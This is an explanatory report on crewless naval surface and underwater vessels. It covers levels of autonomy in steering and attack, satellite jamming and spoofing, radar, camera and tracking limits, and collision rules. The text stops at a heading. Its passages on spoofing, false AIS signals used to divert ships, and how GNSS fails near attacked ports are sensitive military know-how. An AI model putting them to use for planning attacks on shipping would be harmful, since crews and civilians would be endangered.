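# Autonomous navigation, target recognition and attack in crewless naval vessels: how they work and how reliable they are

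## Crewless naval vessels and the difference between steering and attacking alone

A crewless naval vessel is a boat, ship or submersible that a navy operates with nobody aboard. One that stays on the surface is an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), and one that dives is an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV). Navies use them to watch stretches of sea, look for mines and follow submarines. Some carry weapons, while one-way attack craft carry explosives and blow up when they strike. Some need a person to steer every turn by remote control, while others can cross an ocean on a course that software sets and corrects. People call nearly all of them "autonomous", a word that covers two quite different abilities, steering without a person and attacking without a person.

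A crewless vessel's launch point is a fair guide to its size. According to *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the US Navy's small USVs launch from crewed ships and submarines and extend their reach. Its large USVs are about the size of a large patrol craft and leave directly from a pier. They serve as extra missile magazines or sensor platforms, doing work that might otherwise go to a crewed ship. The Corsair, made by the US firm Saronic, is a small USV. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reported that the Navy used it in the summer of 2026 to rescue the pilot and gunner of a helicopter that had come down in the Strait of Hormuz.

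Seahawk is a current example of a larger USV. It has a main hull with an outrigger on each side, displaces 145 long tons fully loaded, and has machinery that should run for months without a crew or routine maintenance, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced the deployment with a carrier strike group in October 2026. The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it was, but Leidos, the contractor that built Seahawk, had already identified the vessel in September.

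The US Navy has deployed the Razorback MK19 UUV with its fleet since fiscal year 2021. Sailors launch and recover it from the shore or a ship's deck, and it gathers intelligence in waters that The Cipher Brief describes as too deep, too shallow or too dangerous for a submarine. The Navy has also ordered five Orcas, a much larger UUV whose Boeing predecessor stayed submerged for three months in a 2017 test, according to marineforum's *The commander stays at home* (2021). Radio does not carry far through seawater, so a UUV at depth usually has no contact with anyone.

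### Levels of autonomy

A vessel under remote control follows steering commands that a person sends over a link. Under supervised autonomy, software sets the course while a person watches and can overrule it. Under full autonomy, nobody watches or nobody could step in. Lawyers and arms-control writers describe much the same levels by whether a person is in, on or off the decision "loop". *From technology to law*, a legal article about sea drones, separates the level of autonomy from the question of whether anyone is aboard. A boat with no crew may depend on an operator for everything, and a ship whose software makes all the operational decisions could still carry people to work its weapons.

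A vessel's level of autonomy can change from one day to the next. A Navy photograph by Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor steering Seahawk by remote control in April 2026. According to a Leidos statement in ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*, the same vessel can navigate on its own, follow the international collision rules (the COLREGs), avoid zones that its operators have closed to it, and switch to a second communications path if the first fails. A backup link only makes sense on a vessel that somebody supervises. Razorback usually has no link while submerged, so it steers with more autonomy than Seahawk, a ship many times its size.

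Attack has its own levels of autonomy, separate from those of steering. A USV carrying missiles in containers on its deck could steer itself across the Pacific and still be unable to fire until an officer approves a target. A sea mine cannot steer, but it explodes beneath any ship that sets off its trigger, without anyone approving the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which held the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons until a 2023 revision, exempted unarmed crewless platforms, however well they steered. It also exempted mines, although they had attacked without human approval for generations.

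The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets with no further human input. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the definition includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person is watching it and can stop it.

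A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only what an operator has selected. But as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses, the operator may select a group, such as a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels", and leave the weapon to find its members. By the time the weapon arrives, the flotilla may have scattered among merchant ships. The article raises this problem with a tank formation and finds no clear answer in the Pentagon's text. If autonomous attack means using force against a target that no person approved, then hitting one ship of an approved flotilla is a borderline case, but hitting a ship that only might have belonged to it is an autonomous attack.

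A weapon may also be capable of more than its owners let it do. The Altius, an aerial drone from the US company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, but its operator reportedly still makes the final call on each engagement. If that procedure changed, the same machine would move up a level of autonomy, with little new engineering and perhaps no visible difference. US policy does not flatly prohibit such a change. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that there is no human-in-the-loop requirement, although officials often cite one. The Department of Defense's directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and for weapons that have proved reliable under realistic conditions. By July 2026 the White House had ordered a review of the directive.

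Some writers define "autonomous" much more strictly. British military doctrine, as quoted by marineforum, reserves the word for a system that can grasp the intent behind an order and choose among courses of action. A system that follows fixed rules is merely "automated". Marineforum also excludes any system that a person can still interrupt, and so finds no autonomous weapon among those it surveys. One of them is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles for hours and dives on an enemy radar when it detects one. Just Security says the Harpy has arguably been an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s. But nobody disputes that once the Harpy is launched, no person picks the particular radar it hits. That fact seems to matter more for judging safety than whether the machine understands anything, which is a reason to prefer the definition by function.

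### The chain from position to attack

A USV crossing a busy strait at night first needs its own position and heading, usually with help from satellite navigation (GNSS). Its radar then picks up an echo that stands out from the waves. Software joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed. It uses the track to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if both hold course and speed. If that distance is too small, the USV turns away. A vessel that only has to cross the strait needs little more. An attack also requires recognising the object, authorising force against it, and getting a weapon to it.

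| Link | What it yields | Use in steering | Use in attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find own position | Where the vessel is and where it is heading | Essential | Essential |
| Detect | Something is there | Essential | Essential against anything that moves |
| Track | The object's position, course and speed | Essential | Essential against anything that moves |
| Avoid | A course that keeps clear | Essential | Needed on the way to the target |
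| Recognise | The object's type, and then whose it is | A rough type is often enough | Type, side and civilian or military character |
| Authorise | Approval of a particular target | None | A person's decision, unless the attack is autonomous |
| Attack | A missile in flight, or a boat on a collision course | None | The purpose of the chain |

Detection means establishing that something is there, say two miles ahead. Classification means assigning it a type, such as a frigate. Identification means establishing which frigate it is, or at least which side it belongs to. Each step requires more from the sensors than the one before. The outline of a hull and a gun may be enough to classify a ship as a frigate, but it may not show which side the ship belongs to, because opposing navies can sail frigates of the same design. Engineers call software that classifies targets automatic target recognition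 (ATR).

A false alarm is a report of a target where there is nothing or only a harmless object. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false reports when most of the traffic is civilian. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 ships pass a sensor and 10 of them are enemy warships. Software that recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 will report about 59 warships, about 50 of them falsely. Such errors are tolerable in steering, where mistaking a wave for a boat leads to a detour, but in an attack each falsely identified target could be a merchant ship with people aboard.

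The claim that progress in autonomous navigation "enables" autonomous attack is partly true. The first four links and the control of course and speed serve both purposes. A collision-avoidance program steers to keep the CPA large, while a one-way attack craft in its last minutes must reduce it to zero, using the same kind of track and the same rudder. A vessel that can reach a distant patrol area and follow a contact without a radio link has also overcome much of the practical difficulty of getting a weapon there.

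But better steering does little to improve the parts of an attack that don't involve navigation. A navigation program can steer clear of anything it doesn't recognise. The COLREGs have different rules for vessels that are fishing or under sail, but they never require anyone to work out whose side a vessel is on. Recognising targets requires examples of what hostile and harmless ships look or sound like, and the ability to navigate safely doesn't provide the judgement that a particular ship is a lawful target. Fixed targets are a partial exception. If an officer enters the coordinates of a pier, a boat that navigates well can hit it with hardly any recognition, because the officer has already chosen the target.

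Claims of progress on any of these links often include a technology readiness level (TRL), a rating on a nine-level scale that originated at NASA. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 7 it works in the setting where it will be used. At level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in real operations. Each rating applies to one technology in one setting, so a vessel with steering at level 8 may have recognition software at level 5. The scale also doesn't measure error rates, so a sensor at level 9 can still raise false alarms every day.

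### How the two abilities developed

Weapons could attack without a person approving the target long before vessels could steer themselves. In 1939 Germany laid mines off the British coast that exploded in response to a ship's magnetic field, part of what sailors call its signature. In September 1943 the German navy brought into service the Zaunkönig, a submarine-launched torpedo that homed on the noise of ships. The submarine's commander decided to fire, which is why marineforum classes the weapon as automated, but sound then guided the torpedo, and it could hit a ship other than the one he intended. Neither weapon could navigate in any serious sense, since the mine waited for ships to pass and the torpedo ran for only minutes. A self-steering vessel could search for weeks and would meet far more harmless ships.

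Germany attacked British warships with remote-controlled boats in the First World War, but crewless vessels that could steer themselves on the open ocean took much longer to develop. In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme to build a crewless ship that could follow quiet diesel-electric submarines, as DARPA's *Anti-Submarine Warfare (ASW) Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV)* describes. The ship had to stay near a moving submarine for a long time while keeping clear of other vessels, so the programme depended heavily on navigation. DARPA said the platform and software would also suit a wide range of other missions.

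The result was Sea Hunter, a 40-metre ship with the same three-hulled layout as its later sister, Seahawk. DARPA christened it in April 2016. Between February and September 2017 it passed three increasingly hard tests of compliance with the COLREGs, according to DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018). The announcement is good evidence that the method worked in the trial scenarios, which would put the method at about TRL 6 or 7, but weak evidence about how often it would fail, because it gave no count of encounters or mistakes. According to Leidos's account in ON&T, Sea Hunter operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles between Pearl Harbor and San Diego in 2026. DARPA built the ship without weapons. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that if the Navy ever armed it, a human would make the decision to use lethal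 force.

Armed USVs spread in the 2020s, and most were remotely controlled. The Turkish ULAQ, a missile boat that operators can control from shore or another ship, passed its first firing test in May 2021. Ukraine began sending explosive boats against the Russian fleet in October 2022. The US Navy planned to put containerised missile launchers on a new class, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. It has since dropped that programme in favour of a "marketplace" of medium USVs, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Changes MUSV Plans Again, Cancelling MASC*.

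According to *From technology to law*, publicly known sea drones mostly keep a person in or on the loop, though classified programmes may differ. Just Security names Project Whiplash, an American effort to build armed jet skis that run by themselves, as one project that could eventually become fully autonomous.

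## How a crewless vessel finds its position and detects what is around it

A crewless vessel's positioning and its detection of nearby vessels can fail separately. If its chart position is badly wrong, it can still keep clear of a tanker that shows on its radar, but even a perfect chart position will not prevent it from hitting a fishing skiff it has not detected.

### Satellite positioning, jamming and spoofing

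A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the travel time of satellite signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time the signal left, and the receiver uses the delay to calculate its distance from that satellite. It needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the measured distance by 300 metres. The signal travels some 20,000 kilometres and arrives fainter than the receiver's own electronic noise, so a low-power transmitter nearby can overpower it.

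Jamming covers the satellite signal with noise, which usually leaves the receiver with no position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a stronger imitation timed to match a false location, so the receiver keeps working but gives a wrong position. Civilian GPS signals generally carry no encryption or authentication (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026). Many merchant ships use only the original civilian signal (Todd Humphreys, *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), and anyone can jam or spoof that signal with freely available tools.

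Every receiver in range of a spoofer picks up the same false signal, so the reported positions of many ships tend to jump at once, often to nearly the same spot. Raymaker and colleagues looked for this pattern in the position reports of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They flagged motion that no ship could make, such as a speed above 60 knots or a jump of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted path, and then kept only the places where several unrelated ships showed it. This left 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Four of the 31 were in the Black Sea, five in the North Sea and Baltic, and one in the Strait of Hormuz. Another was in the Red Sea, at the spot where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground five months later after a spoofing incident.

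Windward, a company that tracks ships, counted an average of 972 ships a day affected by jamming in and around the Strait of Hormuz between 15 and 18 June 2025. The US attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 led to more jamming. It affected nearly 1,100 ships in the Gulf within 24 hours, and Windward counted more than 1,650 on 7 March. Jamming still affected up to 1,000 ships a day in November (Harding, 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*).

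News reports and Windward describe most of this interference as jamming, but many of the ships appeared at false positions, which suggests spoofing. According to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026), about 120 of them appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, reporting speeds of nearly 50 knots without going anywhere.

Windward counted about 6,700 affected ships worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, down from 11,600 in the previous quarter. The Gulf had 57 per cent of the incidents and the Black Sea nearly 20 per cent. Windward adds that jamming continues at all of Russia's oil export ports, to deter drone attacks. GNSS is therefore likely to fail during a USV attack on such a port, near the target, where an accurate position matters most.

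*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) found likely spoofing in the Black Sea around Novorossiysk and Sevastopol, and in the Baltic around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. Near St Petersburg, the reported positions typically jumped about 50 kilometres. The evidence is circumstantial because position reports do not show what signal a ship received. The same method also flagged ships around Amsterdam, where faulty data is a more likely cause.

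Evidence of satellite navigation jamming in the Baltic comes more from official warnings than from counts of affected ships. *Communication from the Governments of Estonia and Finland* (2025), a letter circulated by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, reports that interference in the Gulf of Finland had gone on since the spring of 2024 and that some of it seemed to come from passing ships. Researchers had found the American, Russian, Chinese and European satellite systems being jammed together, so a receiver cannot avoid the jamming simply by switching from one to another. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes two more waves in November 2026. On 22 November, more than 10 per cent of aircraft over parts of the Baltic were affected. Aircraft can receive a jammer's signal from much further away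 than ships can, so that figure is a poor guide to conditions on the water.

The counts also depend heavily on the definition of an affected ship. In the Gulf of Mexico, Raymaker and colleagues found 13 vessels in the worst month under a strict test, which required half an hour of mostly impossible positions, and 1,196 under a loose test, which required only one impossible report. Nearly all of these are merchant ships with civilian receivers. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate but can still be jammed, and some antennas can suppress reception from the direction of a jammer. A cheap one-way attack craft may have neither encrypted signals nor such an antenna.

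A vessel can detect crude spoofing by checking whether its reported position has moved faster than a ship can travel, such as 50 kilometres in a minute. A spoofer can avoid this check by shifting the false position slowly, at speeds a ship could plausibly make, and Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this. To detect it, a vessel needs a source of position that does not depend on satellites.

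### Finding a position without satellites

Finland and Estonia advise crews to lay the radar picture over the chart, because the two coastlines won't line up if the position is false. If GNSS fails, the crew should steer by hand using radar, compass and their own eyes. On a crewless vessel, either software or a remote operator with a working link to the boat has to do this work.

The oldest fallback is dead reckoning, which estimates the boat's position from its course and distance since the last good position. The error grows with distance travelled. At 10 knots, a boat covers 100 nautical miles in ten hours, and a 1 per cent error in distance over that run puts the estimate off by 1 mile. A one-degree compass error puts the boat about 1.7 miles to one side over the same distance. An ordinary speed log measures speed through the water, not over the ground, so it doesn't detect a one-knot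 cross-current that carries the boat a mile sideways every hour.

An inertial system measures the vessel's motion without using any outside signal that an enemy could jam. Accelerometers measure changes of speed and gyroscopes measure turns. A computer adds up the accelerations over time to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. Adding up twice makes small errors grow quickly. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after a time *t*, at least over the first tens of minutes. If *b* is one ten-thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by about 180 metres after 10 minutes and 720 metres after 20. Designers therefore usually combine inertial instruments with a speed measurement, so that the error grows more nearly in proportion to the distance travelled.

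This matters more the longer the interference lasts. Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes, with a median length of 40 minutes. In that time a USV at 20 knots covers about 13 nautical miles, so an error of 1 per cent of the distance travelled puts its estimated position about 250 metres off. That is tolerable in open water but could put the boat aground in a narrow channel. Sixty-eight episodes lasted more than a day, and over a full day the same error rate would put the estimate nearly 5 nautical miles off.

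Landmarks can stop the error from growing. If radar measures the distance to two charted headlands, the vessel can correct its position however far it has travelled. This method doesn't work on the open sea, where there are no landmarks to measure. *Variable-Resolution Virtual Maps for Autonomous Exploration with Unmanned Surface Vehicles (USVs)* (2026) includes a simulated harbour designed with long stretches of open water so that a boat locating itself from its surroundings could lose accuracy there.

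Software can match buoys in a camera image to a chart. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which programs had to find the visible buoys in an image and pair each with its chart marker. About 92 per cent of the winning program's reported detections were correct, but it found only 69 per cent of the buoys. It also started from each marker's expected distance and bearing, which can be calculated only if the boat's rough position is already known. Such a program can refine a dead-reckoned position, but it could not locate a boat that was completely lost.

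A camera can also estimate motion from the way the scene shifts between frames, though this is harder on open water, which has little stable texture for software to follow. Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* on 20 five-minute clips filmed from boats, without giving the software any speed, heading or GPS data. The best entry drifted by an average of 9.15 per cent over stretches of 100 to 800 metres. Assuming a straight course at constant speed gave 28 per cent, and an existing program with its standard settings gave 58 per cent.

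Even the 9.15 per cent figure overstates how well the method would work in practice. A single camera cannot measure absolute distance or compass direction, so the organisers scaled and rotated each estimated path to fit the true one before scoring it. A boat that does not know its true path cannot make that correction. The three leading teams had also tuned some settings using their scores on the test clips. On this evidence, video is a useful check on other instruments but a poor replacement for a speed log and compass.

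Satellite signals barely penetrate the sea, so a submerged vehicle has to navigate without them. Many UUVs carry a Doppler log, which bounces sound off the seabed and measures how the vehicle's motion changes the pitch of the echo. The change is about 2*fv*/*c*, where *f* is the frequency, *v* the speed along the beam and *c* the speed of sound. At 300 kilohertz, a speed of 2 metres per second shifts the echo by 800 hertz. The log uses this shift to measure speed over the seabed, which removes the error from currents, but it works only while the seabed is close enough to return an echo, usually within a few hundred metres. Farther from the seabed, the log can measure speed only relative to the surrounding water.

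Acoustic beacons can give a UUV an actual position. The UUV sends out a sound, a beacon at a surveyed spot on the seabed replies, and half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of sound gives the distance. The error does not build up over a voyage, but it depends on how accurately the UUV knows the speed of sound, which varies with temperature, salinity and depth. A 1 per cent error in the assumed speed makes a 5-kilometre distance wrong by 50 metres. Somebody also has to lay the beacons beforehand, which is hard off an enemy's coast. Without beacons, a UUV can compare the depth beneath it with a seabed map, or surface for a GNSS position. Surfacing exposes it to detection and does not help if GNSS signals are being jammed there.

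### Radar and its horizon

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. An echo from an object one nautical mile away returns after about 12 millionths of a second, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Radar works in darkness and most fog and measures distance directly, so it is usually the main sensor for avoiding other vessels. Its range depends on the height of the antenna and the object, because the curve of the Earth hides low objects.

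The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, about 8,500 kilometres. From an antenna at height *h*, the horizon then lies at the square root of twice that radius times *h*, which comes to about 2.2√*h* nautical miles with *h* in metres. A distant object also rises above the horizon by its own height, so the greatest distance at which radar can detect it is:

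*d* ≈ 2.2(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A small USV with its antenna 2 metres above the water can detect an object 1 metre high at about 5.3 nautical miles. At 40 knots, the USV would reach it in 8 minutes, or in 4 minutes if the object is another boat approaching at the same speed. An antenna on a 20-metre mast can detect the same object at about 12 nautical miles. The small USV can detect a ship with a 20-metre superstructure at about 13 nautical miles, so it gets much more warning of large ships than of boats like itself. The horizon also limits spoofing from the shore. Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a transmitter on the ground can reach a ship's antenna at a maximum range of 26 to 64 kilometres, depending on the height of each.

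These distances are upper limits. Waves also return echoes, called sea clutter, especially close to the boat and in rough weather. The software discards echoes below a set strength, and a threshold high enough to remove the waves also removes small boats. Wooden and fibreglass boats are particularly hard to detect because they reflect much less than steel ones. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a boat that reflects one-sixteenth as much as another must be at half the distance to return an equally strong echo. In a rough sea, the weaker reflector may disappear into the clutter well inside the horizon.

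### AIS, cameras and lidar

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio service through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed every few seconds or minutes. International rules require it on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. It is a cheap way for a USV to get information that radar cannot provide, such as a ship's name. But the USV relies on what other ships transmit, and many small boats transmit nothing.

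AIS positions normally come from GNSS, so a ship that receives a spoofed signal broadcasts a false position to everyone nearby. Humphreys called the result "just chaos on your electronic chart display" in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Crews also switch AIS off. Windward reported a nearly fivefold rise in ships doing so in the second quarter of 2026, with almost 4,000 cases for Russia alone.

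*Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipping association BIMCO, reports that attackers have used false AIS signals to make ships appear near a vessel's course so that it turns or changes speed. A human lookout can see that no ship is there, but a USV whose software treated every AIS report as a real ship would turn to avoid the false one, perhaps towards the attacker. BIMCO advises crews to give radar and visual observation priority over AIS, and the same priority makes sense in software.

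Daylight cameras record colour and shape, and can show wooden boats, swimmers and floating debris that radar misses. They measure direction well but distance badly. Seen from a camera 2 metres above the water, the waterline of a boat 1,000 metres away appears only about 0.05 degrees lower than that of a boat 2,000 metres away, so a small uncorrected tilt of the USV can double the estimated distance. Sun glare and reflections can hide an object or look like one. Fog reduces the camera's range, and spray on the lens can block its view completely.

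Thermal infrared cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so they work at night. They are less effective at detecting objects at nearly the same temperature as the sea, and thick fog and spray still interfere. Makers often combine them with visible-light cameras. *Optical Situational Awareness Integrated on 12m Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Widdows, 2025) describes SEA.AI's Watchkeeper system on a 12-metre USV capable of more than 40 knots. The system uses optical sensors to find low or small objects that radar may miss. The maker calls its tracking reliable even at night but gives no error rates.

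Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a detailed three-dimensional outline of nearby objects. It suits docking and crowded harbours, but its useful range is much shorter than radar's. Calm water reflects most of the light away from the sensor, and spray or fog can return false points.

A single boat's sensors cannot detect what is hidden behind an island or a moored ship. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) tested in simulation whether several USVs could cover one another's blind spots. Pooling their lidar data raised a standard detection score from about 64 to 81 out of 100. At sea, the boats would need good radio links to exchange the data and accurate positions to align it. An enemy can disrupt both by jamming.

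### From detections to tracks

Many systems join successive echoes into a track with a Kalman filter, a method that repeats three steps.

The filter predicts where each object should be now, usually by assuming that it has held its course and speed: new position = old position + velocity × time. The software then matches new detections to these predictions and rejects any that fall too far away. Finally the filter updates the track by moving the prediction part of the way towards the detection:

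*new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)*

The weight *K* depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. In the simplest case it is σ*p*² / (σ*p*² + σ*m*²), where σ*p* is the uncertainty of the prediction and σ*m* that of the measurement. If the prediction is uncertain by 60 metres and the radar measurement by 30, *K* is 0.8. If the echo then appears 50 metres east of the predicted position, the estimate moves 40 metres east and its uncertainty falls to about 27 metres, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The filter corrects its estimate of the object's velocity in the same step.

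Tracking removes many false alarms, because software can wait for several matching echoes before it accepts an object. If clutter produced a false echo at a given spot in one radar sweep out of 100, and each sweep varied independently, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. False echoes from real waves are more likely to repeat, because a patch of breaking sea can return echoes sweep after sweep. Waiting also delays detection. With a radar that turns 24 times a minute, three sweeps take 7.5 seconds, during which a boat at 40 knots travels about 150 metres.

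The assumption of steady motion suits a container ship, which cannot turn quickly, but it works badly for a fast boat, because a sharp turn can take the boat outside the area where the software looks for the next echo. The software may also swap the tracks of two boats that pass close together. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists glare, wakes and rapid changes in appearance among the problems for cameras that recent maritime datasets have exposed.

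Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one track. It works well when the sensors have different weaknesses. A small radar with a beam 2 degrees wide measures distance closely but spreads an object 3 nautical miles away across nearly 200 metres. A camera measures direction much more precisely but distance poorly, so the two together locate the object better than either alone. AIS may then add a name. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined radar, AIS and charts into one overhead picture for a 17-ton crewless vessel. They left out cameras and lidar because fusing their data takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable in fog or violent motion.

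Fusion gives less protection when several inputs depend on the same source. If someone spoofs GNSS over a whole strait, the USV's own position, its place on the chart and the AIS positions of ships around it can all be wrong together, so their agreement is little evidence that they are correct. Radar still measures the distance and bearing of other ships from the USV itself, so it can be used to check AIS. If AIS places a large ship 3 miles away but radar gets no echo from it, the ship is probably not there. Radar cannot check a ship reported 20 miles away, because that is beyond a small USV's radar horizon.

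### How much the detection software misses

Public benchmarks give an idea of how often camera software fails. *Quality-Driven and Diversity-Aware Sample Expansion for Robust Marine Obstacle Segmentation* (2025) describes MODS, which sets standard tests for USVs. In some tests the software draws a box around each object, and in others it labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle. *LaRS* (2023) introduced a more varied benchmark because earlier image collections each came from only a few places. Two of the contests that Kiefer and colleagues ran at the MaCVi workshop in spring 2026 are based on LaRS.

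In one contest, software had to outline and label everything in 1,203 test images. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on finding each object, naming it correctly and tracing its outline. The winner scored about 96 on water, sky and fixed obstacles such as the shore, but only 38 on separate objects such as boats, buoys and swimmers. The method introduced in *PanSR* (2024) still led on separate objects, with 43. Calling a rowing boat a paddle board also lowers the score, so these results do not mean that the software missed most of the boats. Still, detection rates were lowest for the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous.

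The contest for small onboard computers gives figures closer to the performance to expect on a USV. Programs had to process at least 30 images a second on a low-power device. The table covers objects such as boats, buoys and swimmers, and includes the 2025 winner, RSOS-Net, for comparison.

| Program | Real obstacles found | Reports that were real | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSOS-Net (2025 winner) | 67.9% | 66.4% | 85 |
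| DSOS-Net (2026 winner) | 69.7% | 62.6% | 67 |
| PIDNet-S | 56.4% | 54.1% | 68 |
| RSOS_R50 | 67.0% | 41.6% | 96 |
| newlight | 75.8% | 32.1% | 130 |

The 2026 winner missed about three obstacles in ten, and more than a third of its reports were false. The program newlight missed fewer, but two-thirds of its reports were false. A USV that turned for every false report would weave constantly. None of the 2026 entries beat RSOS-Net on the combined score, so a year of work on this task produced no clear improvement.

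Larger computers detect objects more accurately, but sometimes too slowly to be useful. In a contest using thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters, the winning entry scored 83 out of 100 for finding objects when a loosely placed box around each one was enough, and 49 when the score also required tightly placed boxes. It combined six models and took two to three minutes per image on a powerful processor. A boat moving at 40 knots would travel more than a mile in that time. The organisers' simpler program processed about 32 images a second but scored 63 and 31 on the same two measures.

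Darkness remains a serious problem even with several sensors. Kiefer and colleagues also tested programs that combined daylight cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, and measured how well the areas the programs marked as moving obstacles overlapped with the real ones. The winning program's overlap fell from 79 per cent by day to 35 per cent at night. The runner-up's fell from 70 per cent to 7 per cent although it had thermal and lidar data, which do not depend on daylight, so having the right sensors aboard evidently does not ensure that software uses them well.

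All these figures are for single images, but a USV takes many images of the same object as it approaches. Software that misses an obstacle at 1,000 metres may easily detect it at 300, and a tracker can discard a false report that appears only once. However, the glare or low hull that hides an object in one image will often hide it in the next. The boat may also have little time left to react. In the thermal images, the median buoy or other navigational object was only about 8 pixels wide. With a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, a buoy 2 metres wide would appear that wide at about 440 metres, and a boat at 40 knots covers that distance in 21 seconds.

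## How it avoids collisions under the rules of navigation

Once a crewless vessel is tracking another ship, its software has to work out whether the two will collide and, if so, which should turn and in which direction. The COLREGs, which date from 1972, set the rules for which ship turns and which way. IMO's *COLREG* (2026), the current edition, applies them to "all vessels upon the high seas" and in connected waters. It allows warships some latitude over lights and signals, but otherwise makes no exception for them or for vessels with nobody aboard. A navy that sends a USV into a shipping lane therefore needs software that can follow rules written for human officers.

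### The rules that matter most

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing" and by every other suitable means. Its drafters had human lookouts in mind, so whether cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing is open to interpretation. In practice, the harder problem is that camera software still misses many small objects.

Rule 6 requires a vessel to travel at a safe speed, so that it can avoid a collision and stop in a suitable distance. The factors include visibility, traffic, the vessel's own stopping distance, the state of the sea and the chance that radar will miss small craft. For a USV, safe speed depends heavily on the range of its sensors. Slowing from 40 knots to 10 gives it four times as long to react to an object they detect.

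Rule 7 requires a vessel to assume there is a risk of collision if there is any doubt. Rule 8, as printed in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* from the US ocean agency NOAA, calls for avoiding action that is positive, made "in ample time" and large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar, and discourages a series of small changes in course or speed. A human officer can usually satisfy both rules, but a USV that followed Rule 7 by turning for every false detection would go against Rule 8.

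Three more rules cover the basic encounters between two vessels under engine power. Starboard is the right-hand side of a vessel and port is the left.

| Encounter | Who keeps clear | How |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | The overtaking vessel | Stays clear until it is well past, on either side |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | Both | Each turns to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side |
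| Crossing (Rule 15) | The vessel with the other on its starboard side | Turns or slows early, and avoids crossing ahead of the other |

In a crossing, the vessel that must keep clear is the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed at first, so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may act once it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not keeping clear as required, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

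Rule 18 changes these duties for some types of vessel. A vessel under engine power normally gives way to one that is sailing or fishing. The COLREGs count a boat as fishing if its nets, lines or trawls restrict its ability to manoeuvre, but not if it is only trailing trolling lines. A USV therefore has to recognise the gear, or the lights and shapes that fishing vessels display, as well as detect the boat.

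These encounter rules also apply only when the vessels are in sight of each other, which the COLREGs define as one being visible from the other. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and there is no stand-on vessel. If a USV has a good radar track of a ship 4 miles away in haze but can make it out only with a thermal camera, it is unclear from the COLREGs whether the ship is "in sight", and therefore whether the USV should hold its course.

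Finally, Rule 2 makes owners and crews responsible for any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require, even if no other rule mentions it. Under Rule 2, a vessel may also have to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, so a navigation program must be able to do the same.

### Calculating the closest point of approach

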